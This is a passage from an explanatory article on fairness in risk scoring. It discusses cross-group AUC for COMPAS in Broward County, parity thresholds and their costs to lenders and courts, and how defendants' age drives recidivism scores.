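| White reoffender, Black non-reoffender | 0.604 | 0.023 |
| Black non-reoffender, any reoffender | 0.698 | 0.012 |
| White non-reoffender, any reoffender | 0.781 | 0.015 |
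| Black reoffender, any non-reoffender | 0.766 | 0.012 |
| White reoffender, any non-reoffender | 0.641 | 0.019 |

In the first two rows, the model appears slightly more accurate for Black defendants, but the difference is less than two standard errors. The next two rows differ by 0.21, about seven standard errors. A Black defendant who was not rearrested had a 40% chance of ranking as riskier than a random white defendant who was rearrested, while a white defendant who was not rearrested had a 19% chance of ranking as riskier than a random Black defendant who was.

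Kallus and Zhou describe the model as nearly unable to distinguish Black "innocents" from "guilty" white defendants. That is too strong, because the value is 0.604 and a coin toss would give 0.5. A rearrest also does not establish guilt. In the last four rows, race makes a bigger difference to how the model ranks reoffenders (0.766 against 0.641) than non-reoffenders (0.698 against 0.781), so Kallus and Zhou conclude that the main effect is to give risky white defendants too much benefit of the doubt. At the extreme, the model rated 15 white reoffenders as safer than nearly all Black non-reoffenders.

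The result also held with RankBoost, a more complex type of model that learns to rank people directly. The cross-group values were 0.827 and 0.599.

Kallus and Zhou describe the outcome as violent reoffending, but their results are probably about any rearrest. They used files that Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues prepared for *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018), and their sample of 6,167 people matches the data on any rearrest in those files. The data on violent rearrest covers only 4,010 people. The sample also probably includes several hundred people who are neither Black nor white, since Flores and colleagues found only 5,278 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data. Kallus and Zhou do not explain what they did with the others, and one version of the files codes race only as white or not white.

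Becker and colleagues, who work for the German credit bureau SCHUFA, tested COMPAS's own ten-point scores on ProPublica's full file, and their results suggest that these problems do not matter much. The cross-group gap between Black and white defendants was 0.27, larger than in the retrained model, while the average distance between their ordinary ROC curves was only 0.016. Averaged across all thresholds, with more weight on those where more defendants had scores, the false positive rates differed by 16 percentage points and the false negative rates by 15. Both differences disadvantaged Black defendants at every threshold. The scores were close to calibrated, with a difference of 0.034 between the groups that was not statistically significant.

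These findings undercut Northpointe's argument that similar AUCs within each race show that COMPAS treats the races equally. Within-group AUC depends only on how a score orders people within each group, so it doesn't measure how the score ranks one group relative to the other. If a tool doubled every Black defendant's score and no one else's, neither group's AUC would change. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) cites Kallus and Zhou on this point when it criticises the US Justice Department for offering nearly equal AUCs as evidence that its prison risk tool is racially neutral.

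### How much of the gap comes from base rates

A cross-group gap is not enough to show that a score is biased, since the score in the two-group example is calibrated and still has a gap of 34 percentage points. The groups differ only in how their members are spread across the bands. If B's members were spread like A's, all four AUCs would be 0.67. Reoffenders from B and non-reoffenders from A both have an average predicted risk of 41%, so the score barely separates them.

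*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) describes a more extreme case from Grant (2023). A tool scores everyone by one relevant fact, giving professional criminals a high score and amateurs a low one. In a group with a base rate of 83%, the false positive rate is 53% and the false negative rate is 1%. In a group with a base rate of 17%, the false positive rate is 1% and the false negative rate is 53%. These figures give an AUC of 0.73 within each group, but cross-group AUCs of 0.99 and 0.47.

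It is possible to estimate how large a gap base rates alone would produce in Broward. Kallus and Zhou give a formula for scores that follow a bell curve among the reoffenders and non-reoffenders of each group:

xAUC(A, B) = Φ[(average score of A's reoffenders − average score of B's non-reoffenders) / √(sum of the two variances)]

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose that a score is perfectly calibrated, has an AUC of 0.72 for both races, and measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Under these assumptions the variance must be 0.68 in each of the four sets of people, and the reoffenders of each race must score 0.68 higher on average than the non-reoffenders of the same race. ProPublica's base rates of 51.4% and 39.4% then put Black defendants 0.49 above white defendants with the same outcome. The two cross-group values are:

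- Black reoffender, white non-reoffender: Φ[(0.68 + 0.49) / 1.17] = Φ(1.00) = 0.84
- White reoffender, Black non-reoffender: Φ[(0.68 − 0.49) / 1.17] = Φ(0.16) = 0.56

The gap is 0.28, larger than the 0.21 that Kallus and Zhou measured. With an AUC of 0.70, about right for COMPAS, the same calculation gives 0.32, compared with the 0.27 that Becker and colleagues found. These figures are rough because real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, but they suggest that the difference in base rates is enough to explain the whole gap. They also fit the earlier finding that, among defendants with low COMPAS scores, Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants, since scores that understate the difference between groups produce a smaller gap.

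Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when base rates differ, treating the gap as wrong assumes a kind of "equipoise," meaning that a random Black non-reoffender and a random white non-reoffender should face similar risks of misranking, however common reoffending is in each group. A similar intuition underlies equal false positive rates, and people who reject it at a single threshold have little reason to accept it for a whole ranking. The cross-group AUC is useful to people who accept the intuition and want to apply it without choosing a threshold.

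Kallus and Zhou show that the gap can also arise when two groups have the same average score but the score is less precise for one of them. Discarding information can widen the gap. In the redlining variant of the example, where everyone in A has the same score, the cross-group values become 0.88 and 0.35 and the gap grows from 34 points to 53. A large gap is therefore a reason to look for a better score, but an analyst has to work out how much of it base rates would produce before attributing the gap to the score. Neither step accounts for the possibility that unequal policing created part of the difference in base rates.

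### What equal values can hide

A score can also have equal cross-group values and still treat groups very differently. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) describes a credit score on which higher numbers mean safer borrowers. The scores of people who would default are distributed the same way in both groups. Among people who would repay, most of the first group score near the top and a few score very low, while the second group is spread fairly evenly from the middle to the top. A good borrower from either group has the same chance of outranking a defaulter, so the cross-group values are equal. But a bank that lends only to the highest scorers would refuse many more good borrowers from the second group.

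This happens because the measure averages over all thresholds, so a disadvantage at one can cancel an advantage at another. Becker and colleagues prove that a score with equal error rates at every threshold has no cross-group gap, but a score with no cross-group gap can still have unequal error rates. In a test on artificial data, they moved the good-outcome scores of two groups progressively further apart, and neither the ordinary nor the cross-group ROC comparison detected the change. Vogel and colleagues recommend checking that the curves match at the thresholds a lender might use.

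*FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) restricts the measure to people whose scores are in the top part of the ranking, such as the top 10%, because hospitals and other agencies with limited resources make their decisions there. This is probably the more useful figure for an agency that can supervise only a fixed number of people, although it leaves out anyone wrongly scored below the cutoff.

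A judge cannot learn from any form of AUC how often a high score is right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that when a tool with an AUC of 0.70 flags someone, it is right about 70% of the time at a base rate of 50%, but only about 10% of the time at a base rate of 3%. Two groups could therefore have identical cross-group AUCs and very different rates of correct flags.

### Closing the gap

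Developers can remove the gap without improving the score's ability to tell reoffenders from non-reoffenders. Kallus and Zhou do this by changing the scores of the disadvantaged group with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that alters the numbers but keeps the members of the group in the same order. If *x* is a Black defendant's predicted chance of *not* reoffending, the new score is

*h*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*αx* − 2))

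A computer tries values of *α* between 0 and 5 and picks the one that brings the two cross-group values closest together. For the Broward data, it picked 4.70. A Black defendant's predicted risk of 50% would then become a score of 41%, and a predicted risk of 70% would become 64%. White defendants' scores would not change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White reoffender, Black non-reoffender | 0.604 | 0.724 |
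| Black reoffender, white non-reoffender | 0.813 | 0.716 |
| Overall AUC | 0.743 | 0.730 |

The adjustment lowers overall AUC only slightly, but the adjusted scores are no longer calibrated, since about half of the Black defendants with an adjusted score of 41% would reoffend. Black reoffenders would also rank below white non-reoffenders more often, in 28% of pairs instead of 19%. An agency that supervised defendants in order of adjusted score, highest first, would sometimes supervise a white defendant before a Black defendant whose original score was higher.

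Another method shifts one group's scores so that the false positive rates are equal at every threshold. Kallus and Zhou prove that the remaining cross-group gap equals the difference between the two within-group AUCs. In Broward, the gap would fall from 0.21 to 0.036. Most of the original gap is therefore another form of the difference in false positive rates that ProPublica found.

Later researchers have tried to close the gap while losing less accuracy. Cui, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment*, criticise Kallus and Zhou's method for closing the gap without regard to AUC. In their invented example with nine people, two rankings both have no gap, but one has an AUC of 0.56 and the other 0.83. Their own method keeps the order within each group and searches for the merged list that best combines a high AUC with a small gap.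 They tested it on the same 6,167 Broward records, with race coded as white or non-white. Both their method and Kallus and Zhou's brought the gap close to zero on almost all of the datasets they tried, while two methods that build the fairness goal into the model's training left a substantial gap in Broward. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) still takes the training approach, and requires every within-group and cross-group AUC to stay close to the overall AUC.

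Good results on ProPublica's Broward data are weak evidence that any of these methods would help defendants. Horowitz, Lum and Venkatasubramanian argue that datasets like this one contain so many measurement biases and errors that they are a poor test of what an algorithm would do in a real court.

Kallus and Zhou do not recommend adjusting scores. They present the cross-group AUC as a way to diagnose problems, and include the adjustment mainly to show how much distortion it would take to equalize the measure. Because a score provably cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, they doubt that adjustment is the right response, and they warn that it may be impractical or unfair to individuals. Adjustment also requires the agency to score people differently according to their race, whereas the measure assumes that everyone faces the same thresholds, as is usual where the law restricts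 decisions based on race.

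## One threshold for everyone or one for each race

A court or lender can change decisions for one group by adjusting that group's scores and keeping the threshold fixed. It can get the same result by leaving the scores alone and setting a different threshold for each race. Researchers have proposed several parity rules for choosing these thresholds, each of which equalizes some rate across groups. These rules reduce lenders' profits and, when courts use them, public safety. A loose threshold can also hurt the borrowers it is supposed to help.

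### Three parity rules

A decision-maker meets demographic parity by flagging the same share of every group. Equal opportunity covers only people who would not have the bad outcome. The decision-maker has to flag the same share of them in every group, which makes the false positive rates equal. Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. If *D* = 1 means a flag, *Y* = 1 means the bad outcome and *G* is the group, the rules are:

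- Demographic parity: Pr(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 1 | *G* = B)
- Equal opportunity: Pr(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = B)
- Equalised odds: the same as equal opportunity, plus Pr(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = Pr(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B)

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds as replacements for demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro count repayment as the positive outcome, so they describe equal opportunity as equal *true* positive rates. They see two flaws in demographic parity. A lender could meet it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Demographic parity also rules out perfect predictions when base rates differ. In the earlier two-group example, a court that knew the future would detain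 46% of A and 34% of B, unequal rates that demographic parity forbids.

Suppose the court in that example has 700 cells, enough for everyone in the high band. If it fills them by risk alone, it detains 500 people from A and 200 from B. Demographic parity would give each group 350 cells, so the court would detain 350 of the 500 people in A's high band, all of B's high band and half of B's middle band.

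| | A, by risk alone | B, by risk alone | A, demographic parity | B, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People detained | 500 | 200 | 350 | 350 |
| Reoffenders detained | 300 | 120 | 210 | 180 |
| False positive rate | 37% | 12% | 26% | 26% |
| False negative rate | 35% | 65% | 54% | 47% |

In this example, demographic parity also makes the false positive rates almost exactly equal, so the court comes very close to equal opportunity as well. To reach parity, the court releases 150 people from A with a 60% risk and detains 150 people from B with a 40% risk instead. It then detains 390 reoffenders instead of 420, and the number of reoffenders it releases rises by 8%, from 380 to 410.

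The court still does not meet equalised odds, because the false negative rates are 54% and 47%. Each threshold gives a group a pair of error rates, and equalised odds requires both groups to have the same pair. In the example, apart from detaining everyone or no one, only one pair of thresholds does this, and it wrongly detains about 51% of the people in each group who would not reoffend. To meet the rule with fewer wrongful detentions, the court would have to make worse decisions about B on purpose, such as by detaining some of its low-risk members instead of high-risk ones.

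Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that the best way to meet demographic parity or equal opportunity is to set a risk threshold for each group. Demographic parity requires the court to detain the same share of each group. Once that share is set, the court prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each group.

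For equal opportunity, the proof starts with any rule that is not a threshold. Such a rule must detain some lower-risk people in a group while releasing some higher-risk ones. The court can improve on it by releasing some of the lower-risk people and detaining some of the higher-risk people instead. Releasing a lower-risk person removes more expected false positives than detaining a higher-risk person adds, so the court can detain more people than it releases and keep the false positive rate the same. The additional detainees are, on net, all reoffenders, so crime falls. The two groups' thresholds could be the same, but only by coincidence.

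### What parity costs a lender

Hardt and colleagues compared the rules on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had compiled for a report to Congress. The sample covers Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months.

Credit scores differ widely by race. In Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked analysis from a fairness software toolkit, about 7.9% of Black people and 1.8% of white people scored 2 or below on the 0–100 scale that the Federal Reserve used, while 0.1% of Black people and 1.1% of white people scored above 98.

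On the usual scale of 300 to 850, lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, and 82% of people with that score did not default. Hardt and colleagues took 82% as the lender's break-even point. This implies that lending to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would repay. They then found the most profitable thresholds under each rule:

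| Rule | Threshold | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each race, the score at which 82% repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | 620 for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | For each race, the score that refuses the same share of people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two scores for each race, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | For each race, the score that approves the same share of people | 69.8% |

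The most profitable policy also uses race. In this data, Black borrowers default somewhat more often than white borrowers with the same score, so the score at which 82% repay is higher for them. Using the same data and a break-even point of 83%, Valdrighi and colleagues found that the most profitable thresholds were about 655 for Black applicants and 600 for white applicants. A lender that applies 620 to everyone is therefore slightly more lenient towards Black applicants than the most profitable policy would be, and gives up 0.7% of its profit. Even so, among people who would repay, Black people were much less likely to qualify at 620 than white or Asian people.

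For each race, the equal opportunity threshold falls between the maximum-profit threshold and the demographic parity threshold. Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, while demographic parity costs 30.2%. Demographic parity also makes Black people who would repay more likely to get loans than others who would repay.

These profit figures are illustrative, because the data cover default on any account rather than on a new loan. Someone with a score of 620 had only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. A lender that broke even at that rate would lose 49 times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because its higher default rate makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds easier to see.

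Equalised odds is expensive for the lender because credit scores predict default better for white people than for the other groups. Changing thresholds cannot improve the predictions for the other groups, so the lender has to ignore enough of what it knows about white applicants to make its decisions about them equally inaccurate. To do this, it sets two thresholds for each race, approves everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides by lottery in between.

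*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) shows what this lottery does to individual applicants in the same data. On the 0–100 scale, white applicants with scores from 25 to 49.5 all had a 50% chance of a loan, although those at the bottom of the range were 6.6 times as likely to default as those at the top. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as one with a score of 25. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant could get. Small and colleagues replace the flat lottery with one in which the chance of a loan rises smoothly with the score. This keeps the groups' error rates equal and removes the sudden jumps, but an applicant's chances still depend on race.

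### What parity costs a court

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much parity in pretrial detention would reduce public safety, using ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They counted only rearrests for violent crime within two years. They trained their own model on all the available facts about each defendant except race. Its AUC was 0.75, against 0.73 for COMPAS, and adding race did not improve it. In every scenario the court detains 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk.

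If the court uses one threshold, it prevents as much violent crime as the model allows, and it detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who would not be arrested for violence, the figures are 32% and 14%. The table shows the results when the court must follow a parity rule instead. The last row shows a weaker form of demographic parity that requires equal detention rates only among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions.

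| Rule | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal opportunity | 7% | 14% |
| Demographic parity, given prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

If a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants under demographic parity, it detains about 51 people it would have released under a single threshold, and releases 51 riskier people in their place. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the 51 detained people "low risk", meaning only that their risk is below the single threshold.

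The estimates are rough because each test used only about 1,000 defendants, relatively few of whom were arrested for violence. The sample may also contain too many reoffenders, because its follow-up rule has the same flaw as ProPublica's.

The results also depend on holding the number of detainees fixed. A court could meet equal opportunity by keeping the same threshold for white defendants and detaining fewer Black defendants. This would not jail anyone who would otherwise have gone home, but violent crime would rise by more than 7%.

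### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

A single threshold produces these gaps because the groups' risks are spread differently. The threshold matters only for people whose risk is close to it, but an error rate is an average that includes people far above or below it. Economists call this problem inframarginality and encounter it when they test for discrimination in decisions such as police searches of cars. They cannot observe how suspicious an officer has to be before searching a driver, so they try to infer it from average outcomes, which can differ between races even if the officer applies the same standard to everyone.

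Suppose that everyone in group C has a 40% risk, while half of group D has a 20% risk and half has a 60% risk. Both groups have 1,000 members and a base rate of 40%. A court that detains everyone above 50% would detain nobody from C and 500 people from D, of whom 200 would not have reoffended. The false positive rate is 0% in C and 33% in D. Because the base rates are equal, the impossibility results that apply to COMPAS in Broward do not explain this gap. It arises because only D has members above the threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same pattern in two simulated groups with equal average risk, where the group with more high-risk people had higher detention and false positive rates.

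An analyst therefore cannot tell from error rates whether a court applies a double standard, because a single threshold can produce unequal rates. Two thresholds can also produce equal rates, as in the example with 700 cells, where both groups have a false positive rate of 26% because the court is harsher towards members of B than towards equally risky members of A. When an algorithm makes the decision, checking the thresholds directly is a better test.

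### Equal risk or equal error rates

The main argument for a single threshold is that people who pose the same risk should get the same treatment. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that with race-specific thresholds, a court could release a Black defendant and detain a white defendant who is equally risky. Such thresholds might also be illegal.

Corbett-Davies and Goel add that equalising error rates can harm both groups. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the right threshold is 50%. A court in Broward could equalise the false positive rates by lowering the threshold for white defendants, but it would then jail people for whom the harm of detention outweighs the crime it prevents. It could instead raise the threshold for Black defendants, but it would then release people whose detention would prevent more harm than it causes, and many of their victims would probably be Black.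 On this view, any move away from 50% leaves the group it applies to worse off overall, even if it narrows the gap in error rates.

This argument assumes that the risk estimates are accurate, though unequal policing could distort them. It also assumes that detention does the same harm to everyone, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that jailing a child's sole carer does more harm than jailing someone without children.

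Equal opportunity requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in every group. Lenders refuse some of these applicants because they cannot tell them apart from people who would default. Hardt and colleagues argue that the lender should bear the cost of this uncertainty, since the lender can reduce it. A lender that maximises profit has little reason to learn how to predict default in a small group, and may simply refuse most of its members. Under equal opportunity, it has to approve enough of them to reach the same share as in other groups. It loses money on the defaulters it approves, and can reduce those losses by improving its predictions.

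This argument is stronger for lenders than for courts. A bank that adopts equal opportunity loses money on its own mistakes until its predictions improve. When a court adopts it, most of the harm falls on the victims of additional crimes and the lower-risk people in jail. Courts may also have less room to improve their predictions, since the model that Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained on all the available facts raised the AUC by only 0.02.

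Hardt and colleagues do not regard unequal error rates as proof of unfairness. They describe two lenders. One combines an applicant's financial record with a stand-in for race, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. The other uses only income, which predicts repayment directly but differs by race. The first seems to be profiling applicants and the second does not. Yet in their example, scores, outcomes and race are related in exactly the same way for both lenders, so no test based only on those three can tell the lenders apart. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about calibration, and both groups think someone has to examine how the score works.

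Courts can also reduce wrongful detentions without race-specific thresholds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. Community supervision makes each false positive less harmful.

### When a looser threshold hurts borrowers

In lending, lowering the threshold for one group gives more of its creditworthy applicants access to loans, but it also leads to more defaults in that group, which are costly for the borrowers as well as the lender. The Philadelphia Fed describes this trade-off for applicants from low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods.

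Liu and colleagues work out when the harm outweighs the benefit. Suppose that a borrower repays with probability *ρ*, gains *g* points on their credit score if they repay, and loses *l* points if they default. The expected change in their score is

*ρg* − (1 − *ρ*)*l*

A loan raises a borrower's score on average when the chance of repayment, *ρ*, is above *l* / (*g* + *l*), where *g* is the number of points gained by repaying and *l* is the number lost by defaulting. Liu and colleagues assume a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150, so the chance of repayment must be above 150/225, or 67%. The lender's break-even point has the same form, with profit and loss in place of points. It is 80% if a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, as in the earlier example, and 91% if the ratio is ten to one.

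The effect on a group is the sum of these changes over everyone in it who gets a loan. In an invented group of 1,000 applicants, 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 75% chance, 200 have a 60% chance and 400 have a 30% chance. The lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default.

| Share approved | Repayment chance of the last people approved | Average change in the group's scores | Lender's profit from the group |
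|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 75% | +14.3 | $50,000 |
| 60% | 60% | +11.3 | −$150,000 |
| 80% | 30% | −5.3 | −$650,000 |

Without a fairness rule, the lender would approve 20% of the group. The group's average score ends up highest if the lender approves 40%. At 60%, the group is still slightly better off than at 20%, although the last 200 borrowers approved lose points on average. At 80%, the group's average score falls. Demographic parity could lead to an 80% approval rate if the lender approved about the same share of a larger, better-off group.

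Under demographic parity, small groups are the most exposed to loans that lose money. The lender lowers the small group's threshold and raises the large group's until its loss on the last borrower approved in the small group, multiplied by that group's size, equals its profit on the last borrower approved in the large group, multiplied by that group's size. If the small group makes up 10% of applicants, the lender will accept a loss of $9 on its last borrower in that group for each $1 it earns on its last borrower in the large group.

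Liu and colleagues used the 2003 credit scores of Black and white people to test how lending rules affect average scores. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. When a default cost ten times as much, the lender was strict enough with everyone that demographic parity did not lower it. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not lower the Black group's average in either case. In this model, a profit-maximising lender never lowers a group's average score as long as the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than a borrower needs to avoid an expected drop in score.

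Liu and colleagues show that in some populations equal opportunity lowers a group's scores while demographic parity raises them. Equal opportunity can even lead a lender to approve fewer members of the disadvantaged group than if it sought only profit. Both rules are more likely to help if the lender underestimates how many members of that group would repay. Liu and colleagues suggest instead choosing the threshold that raises the group's average score most, subject to a limit on the lender's lost profit. In the invented group, that means approving 40% at a cost of $50,000.

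### When borrowers come back

The profit figures so far come from a single round of lending. In 2026, Valdrighi and colleagues simulated what happens when the same people apply again with the scores they have after the first round, using 500,000 simulated Black and white applicants from the 2003 data. The lender loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. A refusal lowers the applicant's score by 50 points. A default lowers the borrower's score by 150 points, as in Liu and colleagues' model.

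They found that lowering the threshold for Black applicants could reduce the lender's losses in the second round. If repayment adds 75 points to a credit score, then for every threshold from about 580 to about 655, some lower threshold would have been at least as good for both the lender and Black applicants, and better for one of them. The bottom of that range is about 620 if repayment adds only 37.5 points, and about 550 if it adds 150. The threshold for white applicants did not change.

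The lender gains because it learns from the first loan. Suppose it earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default, so it breaks even on an applicant with an 83% chance of repaying. If that applicant repays and comes back with a 90% chance, a second loan earns $400 on average. If the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse them next time. A first loan that earns nothing on average is therefore worth about $333 in the second round. This figure leaves out the first round, when the lender loses money on average on applicants it approves below the break-even point. Whether lowering the threshold is profitable overall depends on how often borrowers return.

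The result also depends on how the lender narrows the gap. When Valdrighi and colleagues let it do so partly by refusing more white applicants, the threshold for white applicants rose from about 600 to as high as 700. White people make up 88% of the sample, and the lost business outweighed the gains from lending to more Black applicants, so the lender did best by ignoring the gap.

Whether the additional Black borrowers are better off depends heavily on how a refusal would affect them. If a refusal lowers a person's credit score by 50 points, a loan is better on average for anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying. If a refusal has no effect on the score, as Liu and colleagues assume, the chance of repaying must be above 67%. Neither assumption comes from data on what happens to people after a lender refuses them.

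A lender's decisions can also become more accurate because its borrowers are doing worse. In one simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that repayment adds nothing to a score and default lowers it. When the lender relaxed the threshold for Black applicants, more of them defaulted and their scores fell. The lender then correctly refused them in the second round, so its decisions became more accurate while Black applicants became less likely to qualify for a loan.

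## Young defendants: how age drives recidivism scores

COMPAS uses a defendant's age but not their race. In the Broward data, age predicts a defendant's score far better than race does. Part of the gap in scores between Black and white defendants is due to the Black defendants being younger on average.

### How much age moves the score

After adjusting for race, sex, number of priors, seriousness of the charge and later rearrest, ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as those aged 25 to 45 to score 5 or more. Black defendants were 1.45 times as likely as white defendants to do so. On the violence score, defendants under 25 were 7.4 times as likely as those aged 25 to 45 to be above the low band (ProPublica reported this as 6.4 times "more likely"), and Black defendants were 1.77 times as likely as white defendants. Age 25 is the cut-off between groups here, as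 in the credit data.

These ratios differ from the odds ratios that people usually quote from this kind of regression. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the weights in a logistic regression add up to the logarithm of the odds. ProPublica's baseline is a white man aged 25 to 45 charged with a felony, with no priors and no new arrest. His total is −1.526, so his chance of a flag is 1/(1 + e^1.526) = 17.9% and his odds are 0.22. Being under 25 adds 1.308, which multiplies the odds by e^1.308 = 3.7. The odds rise to 0.80 and the chance rises to 44.6%, which is 2.5 times the baseline chance.

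| | General score | Violence score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flag, aged 25–45 | 17.9% | 9.6% |
| Chance of a flag, under 25 | 44.6% | 71.2% |
| Ratio of the chances | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Odds ratio | 3.7 | 23 |

In this model the odds ratio is the same for everyone, but the ratio of probabilities shrinks as the starting probability grows. If the same man had five priors, his probability of a flag would be 45% at age 30 and 76% at age 20, a ratio of 1.7. ProPublica's 2.5 therefore describes people with no record. Comparing the model's weights avoids this dependence on the starting probability. For the general score, being under 25 counts for as much as about five priors, and being Black for slightly less than two. For the violence score, being under 25 counts for as much as 23 priors.

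In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) used ProPublica's data to measure how much of the variation in the raw violence score each factor could explain. Age alone explained 57%. Criminal history and the current charge together explained about 20%, and gender and race together explained 10%. Adding age to a model that already contained all the other factors explained another 48%, while no other factor added more than 5%. Age matters less in the general score, where it alone explained 27%.

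Some of this effect may come from things that go with youth but that the data do not record, such as not having a job. Stevenson and Slobogin reply that this makes little practical difference, because young people get much higher scores either way. Their most striking figure is that 18-year-olds have violence scores twice those of 40-year-olds. This ratio is less reliable, because they added five to every raw score to make the numbers positive, and a different constant would change it.

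### From a curve to a step

Recidivism tools use age because involvement in crime rises in early adolescence, peaks in the late teens or early twenties and then declines throughout adulthood, a well-known pattern that criminologists call the age–crime curve. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) puts the peak for violent crime at around 21. Stevenson and Slobogin cite research finding that young people are more impulsive, more easily influenced by their peers and less tied down by commitments.

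Most tools turn this smooth curve into steps. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges in some US courts consult before deciding whether to release a defendant, is a clear example because its formula is public. For the risk of a new arrest, the tool adds 2 points if the defendant is 22 or younger and none if they are 23 or older, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The other items, as listed by *Mapping Pretrial Risk*, are a pending charge (3 points), a prior misdemeanour conviction (1), a prior felony conviction (1), prior violent convictions (up to 2), recent missed court dates (up to 2) and a prior sentence to jail or prison (2). Youth therefore counts for as much as the maximum for prior violent convictions. Staff then convert the total to a score from 1 to 6:

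| Points | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose police arrest a man whose pending charge and one misdemeanour conviction give him 4 points. If he turned 23 that morning, his total is 4 and his score is 3. If he turns 23 the next day, his total is 6 and his score is 4, and he keeps that score after his birthday because the tool counts age at the time of arrest. Turning 23 before the arrest lowers the score by one for almost everyone, because it removes 2 points and each band below the top one is at most two points wide. The exception is people whose other items already add up to 9 or more.

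The effect of that one point on his release depends on where he lives, because each jurisdiction writes its own table matching scores to release conditions. The PSA also uses age in its measure of violence risk, adding a point if the current offence is violent and the defendant is 20 or younger. Its score for missing court does not use age.

With steps, a clerk can add up the score and a defendant can check it. But the tool treats people aged 22 and 23 differently, although their risks are nearly the same, and treats people aged 23 and 60 alike. A simpler rule can change its prediction even more abruptly with age. One example, which Cynthia Rudin and colleagues quote without recommending, predicts a new arrest for any man aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three priors, and for anyone with more than three priors. It would predict a new arrest for a man with one prior at 20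 but not at 21.

The PSA seems to be roughly equally accurate across ages, despite its coarse age steps. In *Justice involvement prediction as individuals age*, Silver, DeMichele and colleagues followed 31,527 defendants aged 18 to 68 in three counties. They expected the tool to underestimate the risk of young people and overestimate that of older ones, but found limited evidence of any difference by age. Monahan and colleagues had earlier found the expected pattern in the tool that federal probation officers use, which put people into wide age groups, such as 26 to 40. Neither study suggests that risk tools exaggerate how often young people are rearrested.

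### COMPAS's age curve and the estimate for race

The formula for COMPAS is secret, but the vendor's guide gives its general form. According to the guide, the violence score is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and scales such as history of violence, with negative weights on the two ages. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tested whether the Broward scores fit that description. They reasoned that the lowest raw score at each age should belong to people with no record before the current arrest. If the guide is accurate, these lowest scores should decrease in a straight line as age rises.

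The minimum scores fall with age along a curve. The minimum violence score drops by about 0.205 a year until age 22, by 0.070 until the mid-thirties, by 0.040 until the late forties and by 0.026 after that. The curve for the general score bends less, with a drop of 0.056 a year until 33.

ProPublica's regression may misestimate racial bias because it sorted everyone into only three age groups. It treats an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age, although on Rudin and colleagues' curve their violence scores differ by 0.92, more than the standard deviation of 0.86 in the raw scores. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, and both ages fall in the middle group. On the curve, general scores differ by 0.34 points between those ages, and violence scores by 0.42. The regression cannot attribute these differences to age, so it may attribute them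 to race.

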